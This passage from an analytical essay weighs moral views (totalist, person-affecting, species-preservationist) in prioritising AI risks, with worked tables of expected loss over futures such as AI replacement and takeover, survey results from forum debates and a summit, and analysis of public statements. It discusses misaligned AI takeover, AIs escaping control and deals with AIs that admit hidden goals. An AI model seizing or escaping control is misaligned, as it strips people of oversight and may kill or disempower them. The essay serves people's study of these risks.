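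Someone who looks only at extinction should choose the pause, since it carries no immediate risk of it. Pressman chooses to press ahead, based on the years of life each future would contain. A population of about 580 million on Earth for a million years would live 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years in total, while Bostrom's lower estimate for a civilisation that settles space is 10³⁴ years. A totalist who treats the collapsed world as worth nothing therefore expects to lose 15% of the future's value by pausing and 3% (10% × 30%) by pressing ahead.

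Person-affecting views also favour pressing ahead, though by a smaller margin. On average, the pause would kill 14.25% of people (15% × 95%), compared with 10% for pressing ahead. A species preservationist would prefer the pause, because some people would survive the war and their descendants could live for tens of thousands of years.

The most doubtful of the several premises behind these results is that pressing ahead carries no risk of nuclear war, since competition over AI could cause one. If pressing ahead also carried more than about a 4.5% risk of the same war, it would kill more people on average than the pause. The totalist would switch to the pause at about 12%. The results also assume that the collapse is permanent. If the survivors had more than an 80% chance of rebuilding, the totalist should choose the pause.

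For a totalist, the successors' value affects whether to press ahead only when the chance of being replaced is between 15% and 50%. At 30%, for example, pressing ahead would lose 9% of the future's expected value if the successors were as good as Pressman assumes, but 30% if they made only paperclips.

Pressman says deliberately bringing about such a replacement would be an atrocity, but he is willing to accept a risk of it. Someone who thinks developers have no right to take that risk with other people's lives would reject the comparison and refuse to go ahead, even if going ahead had the lower expected loss. The choice also leaves out options such as a shorter pause combined with work to prevent nuclear war.

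### A worked example

The hypothetical forecaster's probabilities show how much depends on the moral view. The table gives each of the five futures an invented score out of 100 under each view. The totalist scores are the ones used earlier. The person-affecting scores assume that people now alive would do nearly as well in the mediocre human future as in the best one, and slightly worse under AI rule. The species-preservationist scores reflect a strict version of that view, in which only humankind's survival matters.

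A future's expected loss is its probability multiplied by the number of points it falls short of 100. For the mediocre human future on the totalist view, that is 50% × 90, or 45 points out of a total of 66.9.

| Future | Probability | Totalist score | Share of loss | Person-affecting score | Share of loss | Species-preservationist score | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty world | 2% | 0 | 3% | 0 | 11% | 0 | 20% |
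| AI replacement | 8% | 0 | 12% | 0 | 46% | 0 | 80% |
| Preserved humans | 12% | 1 | 18% | 80 | 14% | 100 | 0% |
| Mediocre human future | 50% | 10 | 67% | 90 | 29% | 100 | 0% |
| Near-best future | 28% | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0% |

Under the same forecast, extinction (the top two rows) accounts for 15% of the loss on the totalist view, 57% on the person-affecting view and all of it on the species-preservationist view.

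One way to test Greenblatt's claim is to change only the chance that a takeover kills everyone, which is 40% in the table. On the totalist view, the loss from takeover is 19.8 points if that chance is 10% and 20.0 points if it is 90%, a difference small enough to ignore. Raising the chance from 10% to 90% increases the loss from 5.6 to 18.4 points on the person-affecting view, and from 2 to 18 points on the species-preservationist view.

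On a person-affecting view, takeover still causes slightly more loss than any other problem, even at 10%. Greenblatt and Christiano are therefore probably right about people deciding whether to work on AI takeover at all. Their claim is much less convincing for people deciding how long to delay AI or how much risk to accept. In Jones's model, for example, people may reasonably accept a 4% risk of death but refuse a 20% one, so they need to know how likely a takeover is to be fatal.

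Shares of the loss also don't measure how much good a particular piece of progress would do. The table below gives the points gained by moving one percentage point of probability from a worse future to a better one. Where there are several better futures, that percentage point is split among them in proportion to their existing probabilities.

| Change of one percentage point | Totalist | Person-affecting | Species-preservationist |
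|---|---|---|---|
| From the empty world to the other four futures except AI replacement | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| From takeover to futures that humans run | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| From AI replacement to preserved humans | 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| From the mediocre human future to the near-best future | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A totalist gains most from improving futures that humans run, and gains almost nothing if a takeover leaves people alive instead of killing them. The other two views rank these two changes in the reverse order. Preventing takeover is worth about the same on all three views. The totalist figure for takeover is based on the assumption that the AIs' civilisation is nearly worthless. If it were worth more than about 42 points, the average for the two futures that humans run, a totalist would have no reason to prevent takeover.

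Someone unsure which view is right could give each a third of the weight. Moving one percentage point of probability out of the empty world is then worth 0.76 points, from AI replacement to preserved humans 0.60, from takeover to human control 0.42, and from the mediocre to the near-best future 0.33. The last of these, the totalist's top priority, now ranks lowest. But this assumes that 100 points represent the same amount of value on every view, and a totalist might say that far more is at stake on theirs. MacAskill and Assadi list five ways of putting moral theories on a common scale and find no agreement on which is correct. They also warn that some methods let the theory with the most extreme stakes dominate, even if it is very unlikely to be true.

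### What different kinds of work change

MacAskill has suggested sorting work by four aims: helping intelligent life from Earth survive, making it more likely that humans run its future, making human-run futures better, and making AI-run futures better. The table lists seven kinds of work and the outcomes each mainly affects.

| Work | Main effect | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Makes takeover less likely | Gives would-be dictators obedient AIs |
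| Delay | Gives people more time to reduce every risk | People die while waiting for better medicine |
| Agreements with AIs | Make takeover less likely, or less deadly | Use resources that humans could have had |
| Shaping the values of AIs that might escape control | Makes takeover less deadly and the AIs' civilisation better | May give AIs goals worth seizing power for |
| Shelters | Make the empty world less likely | Take money from work that would protect more people |
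| Limits on concentrated power | Make the mediocre human future less likely | May make it harder to enforce safety rules |
| Welfare of digital minds | Makes any future with digital minds better | Rights for AIs may make them harder to control |

Delaying AI development comes closest to serving every aim, if people use the time well. Hutchinson gives a pause as an example of work that reduces the risks of both extinction and extreme concentration of power. Another example is protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, who could reveal a dangerous model or a plan to seize power.

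In an agreement with an AI, a developer might promise a model some of what it wants if it admits that its goals differ from the developer's. A model that has only a 5% chance of taking over, and would get nothing if it failed, might prefer a guaranteed share, provided it believed the promise. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it would want at least 5% of what a takeover would bring, but a model that is easily satisfied might accept far less. On a person-affecting view, 5% of distant space is very little to give up for safety. A totalist who expects the AI to waste its share would gain nothing, because they would be giving up 5% of the resources for certain to remove a 5% risk of losing them all.

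The views divide differently over shelters. A shelter that saved 10,000 people from a pandemic that killed everyone else would prevent extinction, which a species preservationist cares about most. A totalist would value it just as highly if the survivors could rebuild. On a person-affecting view it would achieve very little, since it would save only about one person in 800,000. Broader pandemic defences would do much more for people now alive. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, and that some work could reduce those deaths even if it didn't stop a later takeover.

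Shaping the values of AIs that might escape control is useful only if alignment partly fails. For example, developers could train a model to care about people's survival even if it stops obeying them. That would help on person-affecting and species-preservationist views, while a totalist would care more about whether the AI wanted to create good lives elsewhere. The two aims could conflict, because an AI with ambitious ideas for using the galaxies has more reason to want control of them.

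Efforts to limit concentrated power and protect the welfare of digital minds mainly concern what happens if people stay in charge. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, clauses that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and rules that prevent any one company or country from dominating AI. Many of these ideas would also help people who care only about the present, since they too would suffer under a permanent dictatorship. But safety and dispersed power can conflict, as the example of the world government shows, and a ban on dangerous AI might also need strong enforcement.

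### How people in the field rank these aims

In March 2025, users of the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, voted in Tremlett's online debate on where the next talented person or grant should go. They could favour reducing the chance of "our" extinction or increasing the value of futures where "we" survive. Tremlett (2025) explains in *Discussion Thread* that "we" meant all intelligent life from Earth, including AIs. The organisers published the final vote only as an image, in *Best of*, but many voters explained their choices.

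At least six of them thought reducing extinction risk was easier than improving the future in other ways. Shlegeris, for instance, thought making the future better was probably more important but much harder. Under the totalist scores above, this argument favours working to prevent the empty world only if the probability of that world is at least 2.4 times as easy to change as the probability of the mediocre future. About as many voters doubted that the future would be good enough to make survival a priority, often out of concern for animals or digital minds.

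The definition of "we" caused confusion. William Kiely ignored it because under it an AI takeover in which every human died would not count as extinction, and he voted fairly strongly for reducing extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted it and voted the other way, although he thought AI risk deserved the most attention. Tremlett then suggested counting a takeover as extinction if the AIs were not conscious or morally valuable. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would have to agree on what has value before they could agree on what they were voting on.

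The 59 people who shared their answers at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security also rated whether each risk should receive more or fewer resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by humans using AI had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Work on better futures averaged +0.51 and misaligned AI takeover −0.14. The negative score came almost entirely from people who expected human-level AI after 2032.

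These scores reflect where attendees thought extra resources should go, so they don't show that attendees considered misaligned AI unimportant. MacAskill estimates that misalignment already receives 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled work as the danger of humans using AI to seize power. A critic complained that the organisers had given attendees essays promoting work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees had voted many of those essays to the top.

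MacAskill asked 16 people at the same summit where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. In the combined ranking, which he posted in reply to Hutchinson, AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned AI second. Biological risks came fifth, the welfare and rights of AIs seventh, and the governance of space last of nine. MacAskill thinks there is less than a 1% chance that something happens by 2100 that stops life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and more than a 50% chance that something meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation.

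Hutchinson thinks there are good reasons for the shift in focus away from extinction. AI systems understand human wishes better than many people expected, and progress has been gradual enough for ambitious people to plan how to use AI to gain power. But she suspects that fashion and recent politics have also influenced people, and she is unsure how far to change her own priorities.

### Extinction and disempowerment in public argument

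Public statements have named different outcomes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning signed by Hinton, Amodei and many other researchers and executives. Governments adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit that November. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Christiano's statement on joining OpenAI's board followed in September 2026.

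| Statement | Wording | Example futures it clearly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "loss of control of our civilization" | AI replacement, preserved humans |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | "the risk of extinction from AI" | Empty world, AI replacement |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Empty world, AI replacement |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "disempowerment" and "potential human extinction" | Empty world, AI replacement, preserved humans |
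| Christiano, September 2026 | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | AI replacement, preserved humans |

None of these phrases clearly covers the mediocre human future, which accounts for two-thirds of the totalist's loss in the worked example. Not covering it clearly may be sensible in a public statement. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision-making methods should become permanent.

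Everyone knows what "extinction" means, and almost everyone wants to avoid it. *Why say 'longtermism' and not just 'extinction risk'?* recommends talking about extinction in public partly because it is a more practical way to attract people to the subject. But using the word can exaggerate the risk. Someone who puts the probability of takeover at 20%, and accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover kills everyone, should put the probability of extinction from takeover at only 5%. Calling the whole 20% a risk of extinction overstates that risk fourfold. A critic who then argues that AIs would probably spare people may seem to have answered the whole warning, even though the danger of takeover remains.

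"Disempowerment" covers more of what people fear, but it is harder to picture and define. One summit attendee asked how much control most people have over their time even today. The word can also cover human coups and gradual economic change, which call for different policies from a rebellion by AIs. Hutchinson suggests that concentrated power is a useful theme for a broad coalition because many people find it more plausible than extinction. Campaigners therefore also have a reason to check whether they emphasise it because it is likely or because it is popular.

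Pressman objects to arguments that justify a ban on research by a high p(doom) alone. He imagines someone in 1900 who put the chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect at 20%. That person could reasonably have refused to ban industrial machinery, because the right response depended on how the disaster would happen and what could be done about it. Calling every bad outcome "doom" makes it easy to skip those questions.

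Forum member jackva criticised the 2025 debate in *jackva's quick takes*, because few projects clearly affect only extinction or only the quality of the future, and because weighing one against the other in public could alienate potential allies. This is a good point about delay and most alignment work, which people can support for many reasons. It is less convincing for shelters or for shaping the values of AIs that might escape, because whether that work is worth funding depends largely on which outcome is prioritised.

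Campaigners could avoid much of the problem by naming both outcomes, for example saying that AI could permanently take control from humanity and might kill everyone. Critics who doubt that everyone would die would then still have to answer the warning about control.
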